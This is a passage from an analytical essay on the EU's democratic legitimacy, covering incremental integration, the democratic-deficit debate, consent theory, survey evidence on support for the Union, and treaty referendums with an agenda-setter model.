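One good objection to drawing conclusions about the Union from this paradox is that it would equally discredit member states such as France. No legislator ever voted for the full combination of laws in any national statute book, and few people think national law is illegitimate for that reason.

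I think the best answer is that a national parliament can usually repeal old laws by an ordinary majority. If Anna, Ben and Carla lived under such a parliament, any of them could propose repealing all three steps, and everyone would agree. The European treaties are much harder to undo because every member state must consent to any change. So the claim that legitimate steps always produce a legitimate result looks false. But they may do so as long as the people bound by the result can still reject the whole without unbearable hardship.

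### What unanimity prevents

Governments adopted the treaties themselves by unanimity, and the same rule would have stopped Anna, Ben and Carla at Step 1, which Carla would have vetoed. Ben would have vetoed Step 2, and Anna Step 3. In general, if every state correctly judges the effects of each step and vetoes any that would leave it worse off than it was just before that step, no state can end up worse off than it started, because its total gain is the sum of its gains at each step and none of those is negative.

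Unanimity protects a state's interests only as its government understands them. A region or an industry inside the state can still lose at every step. It also doesn't protect anyone from mistakes, as a different example shows. This time all three members must agree, and every step affects them equally.

| | Expected effect | Actual effect | Each member's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | +1 | −3 | −3 |
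| Repair | +2 | +2 | −1 |

All three accept the first step because each expects to gain 1 from it, but each loses 3. Someone then proposes a repair that would recover 2 of that loss. All three accept again, this time with accurate information, because −1 is better than −3. They have agreed unanimously to both steps, and all of them are worse off than if they had done nothing.

The fallback, which is what happens if a proposal fails, got worse between the two votes. Refusing the first step would have left the members at 0, but refusing the repair would have left them at −3. A veto lets each member insist on doing at least as well as the fallback, so it offers little protection once the fallback is bad. The members would also have accepted a repair worth only half a unit, so whoever drafts the proposal has a good deal of power over its terms.

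The members would do better to undo the first step if they could do so without loss. The example works only if each of them would lose more than 1 by undoing it, which makes the repair the better option. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) argue likewise in *Monnet's Error?* that half-built schemes in Europe lead to further integration only if pulling back would hurt the countries involved. They quote Helmut Schmidt, the former West German chancellor, who considered it the euro's great strength that no country could leave without severely damaging its own economy.

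Requiring unanimity can make reversal even harder. In the example everyone suffers equally, so nobody would object to going back. But if one member had gained from the first step, it could veto the repeal, using the same power that had let any member block the step beforehand.

A disappointing result can still be legitimate. People who knowingly take a risk have agreed to the chance of losing, and steps can also turn out better than anyone expected. Consent to the repair can also be real, just as an injured person can consent to an operation they would have refused the day before the accident. But it matters how the members reached −3. They have nobody to blame if they all made an honest mistake, but if the designers of the first step expected it to fail and counted on the repair, the others agreed without knowing what they were being led into.

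### Whether the method needs voters not to see ahead

Guiso and colleagues think something like this happened in Europe. The Monnet of their title is Jean Monnet, the French official behind Schuman's plan and the first president of the High Authority. According to his collaborator George Ball, Monnet recognised that pooling only coal and steel was irrational but hoped the resulting awkwardness would drive governments to pool other industries. Guiso and colleagues also quote Romano Prodi, whom they describe as one of the euro's founding fathers. Prodi said he was sure the euro would force Europe to adopt new economic policy instruments. He said that proposing them was still politically impossible, but that some day there would be a crisis and governments would create them.

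Guiso and colleagues argue that integrating step by step is useful only when voters oppose the end point and do not see it coming. If voters already wanted deep integration, governments could simply propose it. If voters opposed it and fully foresaw where the first step led, they would refuse that step. Guiso and colleagues conclude that the method requires "a certain degree of voters' deception". If they are right, the claim that people validly agreed to each step is hard to defend, because agreement obtained by deception is not valid.

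"Deception" seems too strong as a general description. Deceiving people means leading them to believe something false, and the founders were often open about their aims, as Schuman was about his federation. The preamble to the 1957 Treaty of Rome referred to laying the foundations of "an ever closer union among the peoples of Europe", and every parliament that ratified the treaty could read it. Many later results also surprised the governments themselves. Ministers in 1957 did not foresee the pension ruling of 1990, so they could not have hidden it from voters.

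Still, the phrase "ever closer union" indicates a direction, without specifying how far anyone intends to go. A voter in 1957 could have welcomed closer union expecting cheaper imports, fewer border checks and no more wars with Germany. The phrase contained no reference to a common currency or a court whose rulings would override national statutes. It is good evidence that the founders did not conceal their general aim, but much weaker evidence that anyone agreed to the result.

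The dilemma also assumes that voters who dislike the end point must refuse the first step, which is true only if the first step makes the end point very likely. Suppose a step brings a gain of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of an outcome worth −5. The expected loss is 0.5, so a voter who knows this can still expect a net gain from accepting. A French farmer in 1957 might reasonably have accepted the export markets and trusted a later government to refuse a federation. Guiso and colleagues avoid this problem by supposing that voters "fully anticipated" the effects, but real voters cannot be sure what will follow.

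Voters may also change their minds. Someone who opposes a common currency today may favour it after twenty years of free trade with neighbouring countries, and opinion polls recorded growing approval of membership between 1973 and 1991. Guiso and colleagues call this positive feedback, in which people see the benefits of integration and want more of it, and they contrast it with the pressure that comes from problems in a half-finished scheme. If integration advances because people come to want it, voters at the first step lose nothing by failing to predict their later opinions, since they can act on those opinions when the next step comes up.

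The charge against the method is strongest where its designers expected a crisis to force through something voters would otherwise refuse. Prodi's remark and Ball's account of Monnet both fit that description, although the problems Monnet hoped for in coal and steel were mild enough that governments could still refuse the High Authority its production quotas in 1959. The euro is harder to defend, because a voter who accepted it in the hope of deciding later about common economic policy needed refusal to remain a practical option, and Schmidt admired the euro because leaving it would be so damaging.

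## What the democratic deficit is, and whether there is one

The "democratic deficit" is the gap that critics see between the power of the Union's institutions and citizens' control over them. The phrase came from people who wanted more integration. The Young European Federalists, a youth movement that campaigns for a federal Europe, used it in a manifesto in 1977. David Marquand, a British political scientist and former Labour MP, made it better known in *Parliament for Europe* (1979). He argued that national parliaments would lose control over any matter that ministers decided by majority vote in Brussels, and that an elected European Parliament would have to take it over.

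### Five claims

People who wanted less integration soon took up the phrase as well, and it came to cover a wide range of complaints. In the 1990s Joseph Weiler and two colleagues collected the common ones into a "standard version", as Neuhold recounts in *The EU's democratic problem*. The philosopher Andreas Follesdal and the political scientist Simon Hix later updated the list. Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, set out five claims:

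1. Integration strengthens governments at the expense of national parliaments, which find it much harder to supervise a minister in Brussels than one at home.
2. The European Parliament is too weak to make up for this loss.
3. There are no truly European elections. Parties fight national elections on domestic issues, and voters use European ones to punish or reward their national government.
4. The Union is too distant. Its institutions do not resemble the ones voters know, and the Commission is neither quite a government nor quite a civil service.
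5. Policy drifts away from what voters want, because governments can adopt measures in Brussels that parliaments, courts or trade unions would block at home.

Policy drift is the only one of these complaints that concerns results. The others concern control, and they would remain unanswered even if the Union's laws matched public opinion exactly. Much of the debate is about whether such a match would be enough to make the Union democratic.

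### Majone's regulatory state

The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone thinks the critics are using the wrong standard. As Follesdal and Hix explain his view, the Union is a "regulatory state" that mainly writes rules to correct market failures such as pollution. Such rules can be Pareto improvements, which make some people better off and nobody worse off.

Majone thinks elected majorities should not control such rules, because a majority might use them to take from the minority or to pursue a quick gain against its own long-term interest. Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates for similar reasons, since a government facing an election may be tempted to cut them too far. Majone says the Union lacks credibility rather than democracy. He would improve its credibility with more open procedures, better expertise, review by courts and ombudsmen, and protection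 for minorities. The European Parliament would check the Commission's work and spending but not try to set its direction.

Follesdal and Hix agree that independent experts may be the right people to make decisions that have no losers, but they deny that most of the Union's decisions are like that. Product safety standards come close, but farm subsidies move money from taxpayers to farmers. Most single-market law lies in between, since opening a market helps consumers and hurts firms that had been protected from foreign competition. This seems right, so Majone's argument justifies only a Union that does much less than the real one.

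### Moravcsik's elected governments

In *The Myth of Europe's "Democratic Deficit"*, Moravcsik (2008) argues that critics hold the Union to an ideal that no country meets. He compares the Union with real national democracies, which also leave many decisions to judges and central bankers.

He begins with how little the Union does. It accounts for under 2% of public spending in Europe and leaves pensions, health care and schools almost entirely to its member states. He estimates that only 10–20% of new national laws originate in Brussels. *Still in Democratic Deficit* (Lord 2008), in the same issue of the journal, cites calculations that the Union makes 75% of the new laws binding on its citizens. The two figures probably count different things, because many Union regulations apply directly and never pass through a national parliament.

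Moravcsik then argues that only broad compromises survive, because a proposal must get through the Commission, the Council, Parliament and the courts. Nearly everyone who votes on a proposal has won an election, and Danish and Swedish ministers need their national parliaments' assent before they vote in Brussels. A government that loses in the Council can also try again in Parliament, as Germany did successfully in 2001 over a company takeover law. He concedes only that the European Central Bank is more independent than any national central bank, with no obvious justification for the difference.

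His last argument concerns salience, or how strongly an issue moves people to vote or organise. Voters care most about taxes, welfare and schools, while the Union mostly deals with matters they find dull. If reformers press voters to take part anyway, he expects most to stay uninformed and extremists to dominate the debate.

These arguments answer the charge that Brussels is a runaway bureaucracy, but they are less convincing on policies already in force. The checks that make it hard to pass a law also make it hard to repeal one, so a policy can remain in place after most voters have come to dislike it.

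### What an election would add

Follesdal and Hix concede to Moravcsik that the Union's policies may be close to what the median European voter wants, and they also doubt that the Union has a proven bias against the left. But they argue that a system is not democratic just because its policies match public opinion. A benevolent dictator might give his subjects everything they want, but they would have no way to make him continue and no assurance that his successor would do the same. Voters who can remove their leaders have some protection against both risks.

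Follesdal and Hix also argue that people form their opinions partly by listening to parties debate. Europeans have never had a real contest over the Union, so nobody can know what they would want from it after one. Party debate also builds interest in an issue, so voters' apathy is a poor reason to avoid a contest if the lack of one helped to cause it. They therefore propose that rival candidates, each with a programme, compete for the Commission presidency.

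Moravcsik replies that voters already have plenty of opportunities to influence the Union and ignore them. He grants that many of the Union's laws create winners and losers, but says this does not make people care enough to change how they vote.

Evidence from Britain partly supports each side. Moravcsik reported in 2008 that only 4% of British people considered anything connected with the Union important. In 2016, 72% of the electorate voted on whether to leave it, which suggests that interest can grow quickly once politicians fight over a question. Moravcsik could answer that the campaign was as ill-informed as he had predicted.

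The Union's law on services is a better test because it concerned a single policy. In January 2004 the Commission proposed that a firm working temporarily in another member state should mostly follow its home country's rules. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2013) includes wage rates and pensions among those rules. But the draft exempted the minimum pay of workers a firm sent abroad. Trade unions still had reason to worry, because the draft limited the host country's power to check on those workers.

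Majone's theory fits this case badly. Customers would have gained from cheaper services, but builders in high-wage countries could have lost work to competitors from low-wage ones. The proposal became a major public issue in France only in 2005, when opponents of the European Constitution campaigned against it. Voters took an interest in a technical-looking law once somebody explained what was at stake, as Follesdal and Hix would expect.

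The outcome supports Moravcsik, however, because the Union responded to public anger without an election for a European government. Governments called for changes in March 2005, Parliament removed the home-country rule the following February, and a milder law passed in December 2006. But voters could not reward or punish those responsible. The Commission that wrote the draft had left office on schedule in 2004, and French people who hated the proposal instead voted against a constitution that did not contain it.

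### Input, output and throughput

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced two terms that make this disagreement easier to state. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from good results. A fairly elected mayor who lets the drains fail has input legitimacy but little output legitimacy, while a competent administrator sent by the capital may get good results without a mandate from the town.

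Scharpf thinks democracy needs both. He concluded that the Union had to rely mainly on results, because Europeans do not elect a European government and lack a strong common identity. According to Schmidt, an American political scientist, Scharpf has since come to doubt the results too, partly because the Court of Justice has put the single market ahead of national social protection.

Schmidt also disputes the comparison between the Union's independent bodies and national ones. A national regulator works in what she calls the "shadow of politics", because a parliament that dislikes its decisions can change its powers. European voters have no government that could do the same, and changing the European Central Bank's mandate would require every member state's consent. She notes that even Majone now questions whether independent regulators reliably produce good policy.

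Schmidt adds a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between participation and results. It depends on whether officials work competently, answer for their decisions, publish what they are doing and listen to the people affected. She argues that failures here do more harm than successes do good. In 1999 the Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over a scandal in which one commissioner had given a contract to her own dentist. The affair overshadowed the Commission's work on the euro and on admitting new members, whereas few people would admire an administration merely for avoiding such favouritism.

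Good procedure therefore cannot make up for bad results or weak participation, a point that *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) repeats. Suppose a planning office publishes every document about a new motorway, hears every resident and gives full reasons for its decision. The residents can trust that the office is honest, but they have not agreed to the motorway, and the hearings do not show that the office had any right to build it. Likewise, the Union's consultations and published documents can improve how officials use a power, but they do not show that anyone consented to officials having it.

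### Opposing a policy or opposing the Union

The Irish political scientist Peter Mair argued that weak participation also affects the Union's survival. *Political Opposition and the European Union* (Mair 2007) borrows a short history of democracy from the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Citizens first gained the right to vote, then the right to representation, and finally the right to organise an opposition that could campaign against the government. Mair thinks the Union has reached only the second stage.

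A French voter who dislikes the government's tax policy can vote for the opposition without opposing France. But if she dislikes a European policy, she has no European opposition to vote for. Mair expects people in her position either to give up or to turn against the Union itself.

He blames party leaders as much as institutions. National elections choose the governments that negotiate treaties, but the main parties avoid the subject of integration in those campaigns. They prefer to raise it in European elections, although the European Parliament cannot change the treaties. Even opponents of the Union do this. Two Danish movements won almost a quarter of their country's vote in the 1999 European election, but chose not to contest the issue in elections to the Danish parliament.

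Opponents of a single policy sometimes succeed within the system. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on copyright and fake goods that critics saw as a threat to internet freedom. Crespy and Parks's *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU* describes how members of the European Parliament and digital-rights groups built a coalition against it, helped by street protests. In July 2012 Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. Opponents could defeat ACTA without opposing the Union itself. But the treaty was not yet in force, and an existing law would have been harder to remove.

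Mair's explanation is also incomplete. Parties and candidates hostile to the whole political establishment have done well in countries with a clear contest between government and opposition, including the United States in 2016. Some people oppose the Union because they want their own country to make the decisions, and a better choice of European parties would not satisfy them.

### The five claims today

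Follesdal and Hix wrote before the Lisbon Treaty, and the claim that the European Parliament is too weak has dated most since then. In 2005 the Parliament could only delay most laws, and the Council had the last word on most farm spending. The Parliament now shares power equally with the Council over most laws and the whole annual budget. But it still cannot formally propose a law. The Council can also exclude it by using the emergency powers in Article 122, as work published in 2025 by Kreilinger and by Leichsenring and Popp shows.

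The Harvard political scientist Peter Hall (2013) argues in *Democracy in the European Union* that sharing decisions between Parliament and the Council has made it harder for voters to know whom to hold responsible. A stronger Parliament can therefore make the Union feel more distant.

National parliaments gained less. If a third of them object that the issue a proposal addresses should be left to the member states, the Commission must review the proposal, but can still go ahead with it. They reached this threshold in 2012, 2013 and 2016. The Commission withdrew the first proposal, on the right to strike, and kept the other two.

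Since 2014 the main European party families have named lead candidates for Commission President before European elections, a change that Follesdal and Hix recommended.

| Election | Turnout | Largest party's lead candidate | Commission President afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 42.6% | Jean-Claude Juncker | Jean-Claude Juncker |
| 2019 | 50.7% | Manfred Weber | Ursula von der Leyen |
| 2024 | 50.7% | Ursula von der Leyen | Ursula von der Leyen |

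In 2019 the governments passed over Weber and proposed von der Leyen, who had not been a candidate. Parliament elected her with nine more votes than she needed. She was a candidate for Commission president in 2024, but she didn't run for a seat in Parliament, so her name wasn't on any ballot paper. Turnout has risen from its low in 2014 but remains below the 62% of 1979.

European election campaigns are still largely national. When the National Rally won the 2024 European election in France, President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly that evening. He treated a vote for the European Parliament as a verdict on his government, much as Follesdal and Hix had described.

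Reforms have also done less than reformers hoped to answer the claim that the Union is too distant. The Council now votes on laws in public, but negotiators from the Council, Parliament and Commission usually settle the text beforehand in closed meetings. A million citizens can ask the Commission to propose a law, but Neuhold judges that this right has had little effect on policy.

Policy drift is the hardest claim to assess, partly because nobody agrees on what voters would want after a proper debate. Critics usually say that the Union favours markets over workers, but the evidence since 2006 is mixed. Governments that took rescue loans during the eurozone crisis had to make deep spending cuts. In 2018, however, the Union gave workers sent abroad by their employers a right to the host country's general pay rules, not only its minimum wage.

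### Two deficits

The phrase "democratic deficit" combines two complaints that need different remedies. The first is that citizens have too little control over daily policy, meaning what the Union does with its powers. The second is that they have too little control over how far integration goes, meaning which powers the Union has and whether citizens can take any back. Mair similarly distinguished conflicts over policy from conflicts over the European system itself.

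If Europeans elected the Commission President directly and the winner's programme regularly became law, they would have much more control over day-to-day policy. But a voter who wanted her country to run its own trade policy again could back the winning candidate and still not get it, because that would take a treaty change. Conversely, if every country held a referendum on every treaty, citizens could refuse new powers for the Union and still have no say over next year's fishing quotas.

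The step-by-step growth of the Union's authority mainly affects control over how far integration goes. Moravcsik has a good defence of each treaty, since elected governments agreed to it, but his argument about salience is weaker for the whole series. Voters may reasonably ignore each small transfer of power but care a great deal about the total. They have no election in which to act on that concern, because politicians rarely discuss the total in national campaigns and European elections cannot change it.

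The two kinds of control overlap. When the Council used Article 122 to lend money for weapons, it chose a policy and stretched the limits of its power. Even so, giving citizens more control over daily policy could leave them with less control over how far integration goes, because a Commission President with fifty million votes would have a stronger case for new powers than one chosen by governments. Follesdal and Hix reply that a contested election could just as well produce less European policy. It could, but a President who chose to do less would still leave the same powers in Brussels for the next one.

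## Whether public acquiescence or later acceptance confers legitimacy

A defender of the Union can give up the claim that Europeans agreed to the result in advance, and argue instead that an authority may not need earlier permission if people put up with it or come to approve of it. Europeans have lived under common institutions for more than seventy years, and many tell pollsters they are glad their country belongs to the Union.

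### Consent, silence and approval

Suppose four people share a flat. If one of them proposes hiring a cleaner and the others say yes, the others give express consent. If one of them says she will book the cleaner on Friday unless someone objects, and nobody does, their silence is tacit consent, because everyone knows what it means. If a cleaner starts turning up and the others pay their share without comment, they acquiesce. They may be content, want to avoid a row, or not have noticed the charge. If they say a year later that they are glad of the cleaner, they endorse an arrangement they never agreed to.

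For any of this to count as permission, the flatmates must know what they are accepting, including the price. They need a real alternative, which they lack if refusing means moving out. They also need a way to refuse that the others would recognise, such as replying before Friday. Even a spoken yes doesn't count if someone gives it under threat. Acquiescence is weaker still, because nobody has asked a question, so silence can't be taken as an answer. Later endorsement can meet all three conditions, as in contract law, where a client can adopt a deal that an agent signed without authority, provided the client knows the important facts and is free to reject it.

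Locke relied on tacit consent because few people ever swear allegiance to a government. He held that anyone who uses any part of a country's territory agrees to obey its laws while there, even by lodging for a week or travelling on the highway. By that standard, a Belgian who drives into France without stopping at the border has agreed to the rules that removed the checks, even if he is on his way to a rally against them.

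David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages cannot freely choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, because he would drown if he left.

Hume's passenger was carried aboard a ship asleep and cannot safely leave. The first problem applies only partly to Europe. Schuman announced his aim, so voters in the 1950s could know what was planned. But a German old enough to vote in 1957 is now at least 90, and nearly everyone younger reached voting age after the project had begun. Leaving is much safer for Europeans than for the passenger, since a citizen can campaign for her country to withdraw. However, she needs a majority of her compatriots to agree, and if her country uses the euro, withdrawal would be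 expensive for all of them.

Hume thought people owe governments obedience even without having consented to them, because society could not survive without government. A defender of the Union could make a similar argument from its benefits, but that would be an argument from output legitimacy and would not show that citizens had consented.

### From permissive consensus to constraining dissensus

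In *Europe's Would-Be Polity* (1970), the American political scientists Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold described public opinion in the early Community as a "permissive consensus". Most people broadly favoured integration but knew little about it and cared more about other things. Leaders could therefore do much as they liked, within broad limits.

The public's support for European unity looks like acquiescence. Favouring unity in general did not mean knowing how the Court of Justice had interpreted the treaty. Voters could refuse, but only clumsily. An Italian who objected to the common market in 1958 could vote Communist, but that meant supporting the rest of the Communist programme as well.

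Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks (2009) argued that a "constraining dissensus" had replaced this consensus since Maastricht. Integration had reached issues that people connected with national identity, and parties, especially on the radical right, could win votes by opposing it. Leaders negotiating in Brussels had to worry about opponents at home, who could sometimes stop a treaty in a referendum.

Organised opposition made public agreement harder to get but more meaningful. A voter who backs a pro-European party after hearing the case against it comes closer to consenting than a voter in 1970 who had never thought about the matter. The earlier silence does not seem to have been real permission, though a defender might argue that it was, since people objected once they cared. By the time an organised opposition appeared, the primacy of European law was almost thirty years old, and voters who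 began to care about it in 1992 could no longer refuse it separately.

### Forty years of survey answers

*Monnet's Error?* contains the fullest test of whether integration made people want more of it. Guiso and colleagues used Eurobarometer surveys, which the European Commission has sponsored since the 1970s, from the 15 countries that had joined by 1995. Their main data were nearly 1.2 million answers, from 1973 to 2012, on whether people thought their country's membership was good, bad or neither. They also used questions on whether people thought their country had benefited, whether they supported a single currency, and whether they tended to trust the Union and the European Central Bank.

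The figures show only the share of people who answered that membership was "good", so Britain's 36% in 1973 does not mean that 64% thought it was bad. Many people may have had no strong view.

Approval rose between 1973 and 1991, mostly in Greece and in northern countries that were initially sceptical. It then fell sharply until 1997. Trust in the Union, which the surveys covered only from 1997, collapsed during the eurozone crisis.

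| | Membership "good", late 1991 | Membership "good", 2012 | Trust in the Union, about 2007 | Trust in the Union, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | over 80% | 44% | 70% | 20% |
| Centre | 61% | 60% | 62% | 37% |
| North | 59% | 53% | 59% | 35% |

The 1991 figures are partly estimates, because Austria, Finland and Sweden had not yet joined and the authors filled the gaps with scores from 1995. Even so, the table fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that support fell at every step forward and never recovered. In the central group, which includes France and Germany, approval of membership in 2012 was almost back at its peak, and the lasting loss was mainly in the South.

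The size of the Maastricht effect depends heavily on the method. After allowing for permanent differences between countries, Guiso and colleagues find that approval was 2.0 percentage points lower from 1992 to 2003 than before, and another 3.3 points lower from 2004. When they add unemployment, government borrowing costs and a separate change for the South after 2004, the estimated drop after Maastricht grows to 6.7 points. A very similar calculation in the 2014 version of their paper gives 1.6. Approval falls after Maastricht in all three estimates, but they differ too much to show whether the loss was small or substantial.

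Unemployment mattered in every version. In the 2015 tables, each extra percentage point of unemployment is associated with a 0.6-point fall in approval. The text describes this as 10% of the average level, but average approval was about 61%, so the fall is closer to 1%.

### Comparing groups before and after

Eurobarometer interviews different people each time, so it cannot show whether any individual changed her mind. Guiso and colleagues therefore used a pseudo-panel, sorting respondents into groups by age, sex, nationality, education and job. One group might be Dutch women of similar age and schooling who worked in offices. They averaged the answers in each group and compared matching groups across two surveys around each of three events.

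In the Maastricht comparison, support for a European government answerable to the European Parliament fell between March 1992 and March 1993, from 76% to 65% in the central countries and from 50% to 40% in the northern ones. When a group's support for the single market fell by 10 points, its approval of membership also tended to fall, by about 2.8 points. The same drop in support for the single currency was associated with a 1.6-point fall in approval, and the same drop in support for a European government with a 1.5-point fall.

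The 2014 and 2015 versions differ on the enlargement of 2004, when ten countries joined, most of them from the former Eastern bloc. In the 2014 abstract, Guiso and colleagues named it with Maastricht as a step that seemed to have reduced support. They left it out of the 2015 abstract, although they still wrote in the conclusion that support dropped at every step forward. The tables are more consistent with the 2015 abstract. When the estimates allow the South to differ, the change after 2004 in the other countries is close to zero, while support fell 11 points more in the South. That estimate covers every year up to 2012, so it probably includes some of the effect of the crisis. The 2015 version also adds a before-and-after comparison for approval of membership. Groups that became more pessimistic about their national economy also became less favourable to membership, but all the factors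 together explain only about 4% of the variation.

Between 2009 and 2013, during the eurozone crisis, a group that rated the national job situation one point worse tended to lose 7.8 points of trust in the Union and 5.1 points of support for the euro. A standard formula based on inflation and unemployment gives a recommended interest rate for each country. The European Central Bank's actual rate was furthest from the recommended one in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Countries with larger gaps lost more trust in the bank but did not lose more support for the euro.

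Guiso and colleagues admit that they cannot clearly establish cause from their data. In the twelve months after governments signed the Maastricht Treaty, markets forced Britain and Italy out of the European exchange-rate system and the single market took effect. The researchers doubt that the currency turmoil was the main factor, since approval did not fall especially far in those two countries, but they have no data from 1992 and 1993 on whether people expected the economy to get worse. They also suggest that official publicity may have temporarily raised support before Maastricht. When opinion on the single market and opinion on membership fall together, either could be causing the other, or a general disappointment with politics could be causing both.

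### Support for a currency that is hard to leave

In southern Europe, trust in the European Central Bank fell from 64% in 2008 to 24% in 2013, while support for the euro stayed at around 60%. A 2014 Pew Research Center survey found the same split in Greece, where 71% opposed giving the Union more power over economic problems but 69% wanted to keep the euro.

Perhaps Greeks liked the currency but disliked how others ran it. Guiso and colleagues also consider another explanation, that people supported the euro because they feared what would happen if they left. As evidence, they point out that support for the euro fell from 61% to 43% in Britain, Denmark and Sweden, which had kept their own currencies and faced no such danger. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because people in those countries could see the crisis on the news and had never had the daily convenience of the euro.

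Fear of leaving is a good reason to stay. But Hume's passenger stays on the ship for a similar reason, and we can infer little from that about whether he accepts the captain's right to command.

### Whether power can come first

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gives later acceptance a larger role in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argues that justice requires an authority strong enough to enforce common rules, and that no such authority exists for the world as a whole. Powerful states are unlikely to create a fair one from the start, because fairness would require them to give up too much. They are more likely to build institutions that serve their own interests. Once those institutions hold real power, the people under them can make demands of them and may in time force them to become legitimate. Nagel thinks states developed this way, with kings concentrating power long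 before their subjects won any control over it.

The European Parliament partly fits this pattern. The High Authority began issuing binding decisions long before citizens elected the Parliament or it gained an equal say over most laws.

Nagel's argument helps defenders of the Union less than it may seem to. Nagel predicts how legitimate authority might arise, but that prediction does not give anyone the right to hold illegitimate power in the meantime. The argument also depends on people challenging that power and changing it, so an absolute monarch would not become legitimate just because his subjects grew fond of him.

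### Getting used to what cannot change

People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, and philosophers call the resulting preference adaptive. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines this and takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If approval arises this way, an authority could gain it simply by making itself hard to leave. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly argued that people's acceptance of a power does not justify that power if the power itself produced the acceptance.

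Applied strictly, Williams's test would count against most countries, since national schools teach children to be loyal citizens on a scale Brussels could never match. The survey record is also hard to explain by adaptation alone. Approval of the Union fell after Maastricht even as leaving became harder, whereas it should have risen if Europeans simply learned to like whatever they could not change. People were still judging the Union even where leaving the euro would have been especially dangerous, as it would have been for several countries in the South, the region where trust in the Union fell furthest.

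That makes the later recovery in public support harder to dismiss. In a survey for the European Parliament in early 2025, 74% of respondents said their country had benefited from membership, the highest share since the question was first asked in 1983. That spring, Eurobarometer found that 52% trusted the Union, the most since 2007, and that support for the euro was 74% across the Union and 83% in the countries that use it. These surveys cover 27 countries and no longer include Britain, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

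The more recent *Future nostalgia* (2026), a study by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), found a gloomier mood. An AI system moderated its 5,834 interviews in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Britain in May and June 2026. Many people wanted a stronger and more united Europe but could not picture a believable way to achieve it. The Romanian journalist Andronic (2026), in *68% dintre europeni consideră că Uniunea Europeană „s-a deteriorat”. Studiu ECFR*, cites figures from the French newspaper Le Figaro showing that 68% thought the Union's situation had got worse and 73% wanted a strong common response to Europe's problems. Only 35% favoured more unity and political integration, while 13% wanted less Europe or none. Andronic warns against treating six countries as the whole Union.

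These answers are good evidence that most Europeans want some kind of union, but weaker evidence that they endorse the current one. Guiso and colleagues complain that Eurobarometer avoids questions likely to produce clearly anti-European answers. Its membership question also covers all of the union's powers at once. A Dutch voter who would keep the single market but return farm policy to The Hague may well answer that membership is good, and her answer would not show that she objects to the union's control of farm policy.

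## What happened when voters rejected European treaties

In a treaty referendum, voters accept or refuse one particular step, whereas surveys measure their opinion of the Union in general. Most countries leave that decision to their parliaments. Denmark's constitution requires a referendum on a transfer of sovereignty unless five-sixths of its parliament approves. Ireland has needed its voters' consent for major treaty changes since a Supreme Court ruling in 1987. France and the Netherlands were not required to hold referendums in 2005 but chose to, and the Dutch one was only advisory.

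Voters said No in five of these eight referendums:

| Country and date | Treaty | Result | Turnout | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2 June 1992 | Maastricht | 50.7% No | 83.1% | Four opt-outs and a second vote |
| Denmark, 18 May 1993 | Maastricht, with the opt-outs | 56.7% Yes | 86.5% | Denmark ratified |
| Ireland, 7 June 2001 | Nice | 53.9% No | 34.8% | Declarations on neutrality and a second vote |
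| Ireland, 19 October 2002 | Nice | 62.9% Yes | 49.5% | Ireland ratified |
| France, 29 May 2005 | Constitution for Europe | 54.7% No | 69.4% | Parliament ratified Lisbon in 2008 |
| Netherlands, 1 June 2005 | Constitution for Europe | 61.5% No | 63.3% | Parliament ratified Lisbon in 2008 |
| Ireland, 12 June 2008 | Lisbon | 53.4% No | 53.1% | Guarantees and a second vote |
| Ireland, 2 October 2009 | Lisbon | 67.1% Yes | 59% | Ireland ratified |

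The Greek vote of 2015 was about the terms of a loan, and the British vote of 2016 was about leaving the Union, so neither belongs in this list.

### What changed before the second votes

Denmark won the largest concessions. At Edinburgh in December 1992, the other governments agreed that it could stay out of the single currency, common defence, common lawmaking on justice and policing, and Union citizenship. The treaty's text stayed the same, and opponents campaigned on the slogan "Not a comma is moved". They were partly right, because the original treaty already allowed Denmark to stay out of the single currency.

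But the opt-outs constrained Danish politicians, who promised not to give one up without another referendum. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000, and in 2015 they refused to swap the justice opt-out for a right to join measures case by case. They voted to give up the defence opt-out in June 2022, by 66.9% to 33.1%, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Ireland got less after its voters rejected the Treaty of Nice. At Seville in June 2002, Ireland and the other members each declared that the treaty did not affect Irish military neutrality. The declarations confirmed what the treaty meant without changing it. The Irish government offered voters a firmer guarantee at home, a constitutional amendment barring the country from joining a common European defence unless voters agreed.

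Ireland's vote against the Lisbon Treaty led to a change that applied to every member state. The treaty would have cut the Commission to two-thirds of the number of member states from 2014, leaving each country without a commissioner for five years in every fifteen. In December 2008 EU leaders agreed to use a clause in the treaty to keep one commissioner per state. This was a gain over Lisbon as written. The Nice Treaty, then in force, also required a smaller Commission.

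In June 2009 the governments added legally binding guarantees that Lisbon did not affect Irish tax rates, abortion law or neutrality, along with a weaker declaration on workers' rights. Most of this denied false claims about the treaty, but it still mattered politically because most No voters in 2008 had believed them.

### How the fallback limits what voters accept

In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled how officials who decide what goes on the ballot can get voters to approve larger budgets than the voters want. The same reasoning applies to treaties and helps to explain these votes.

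Suppose integration is measured on a scale from 0 (entirely separate states) to 10 (a federal state). The median voter has as many people wanting less integration than she does as wanting more. She wants 4, and likes a result less the further it is from 4 in either direction. A proposal passes if she accepts it. The proposer wants 10 and alone decides what she votes on.

If the fallback is 2, refusing leaves her two points below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 6, which is two points above it. The proposer asks for 6 and gets it, assuming she votes Yes when she is indifferent. In general, the most she accepts is twice her ideal point minus the fallback.

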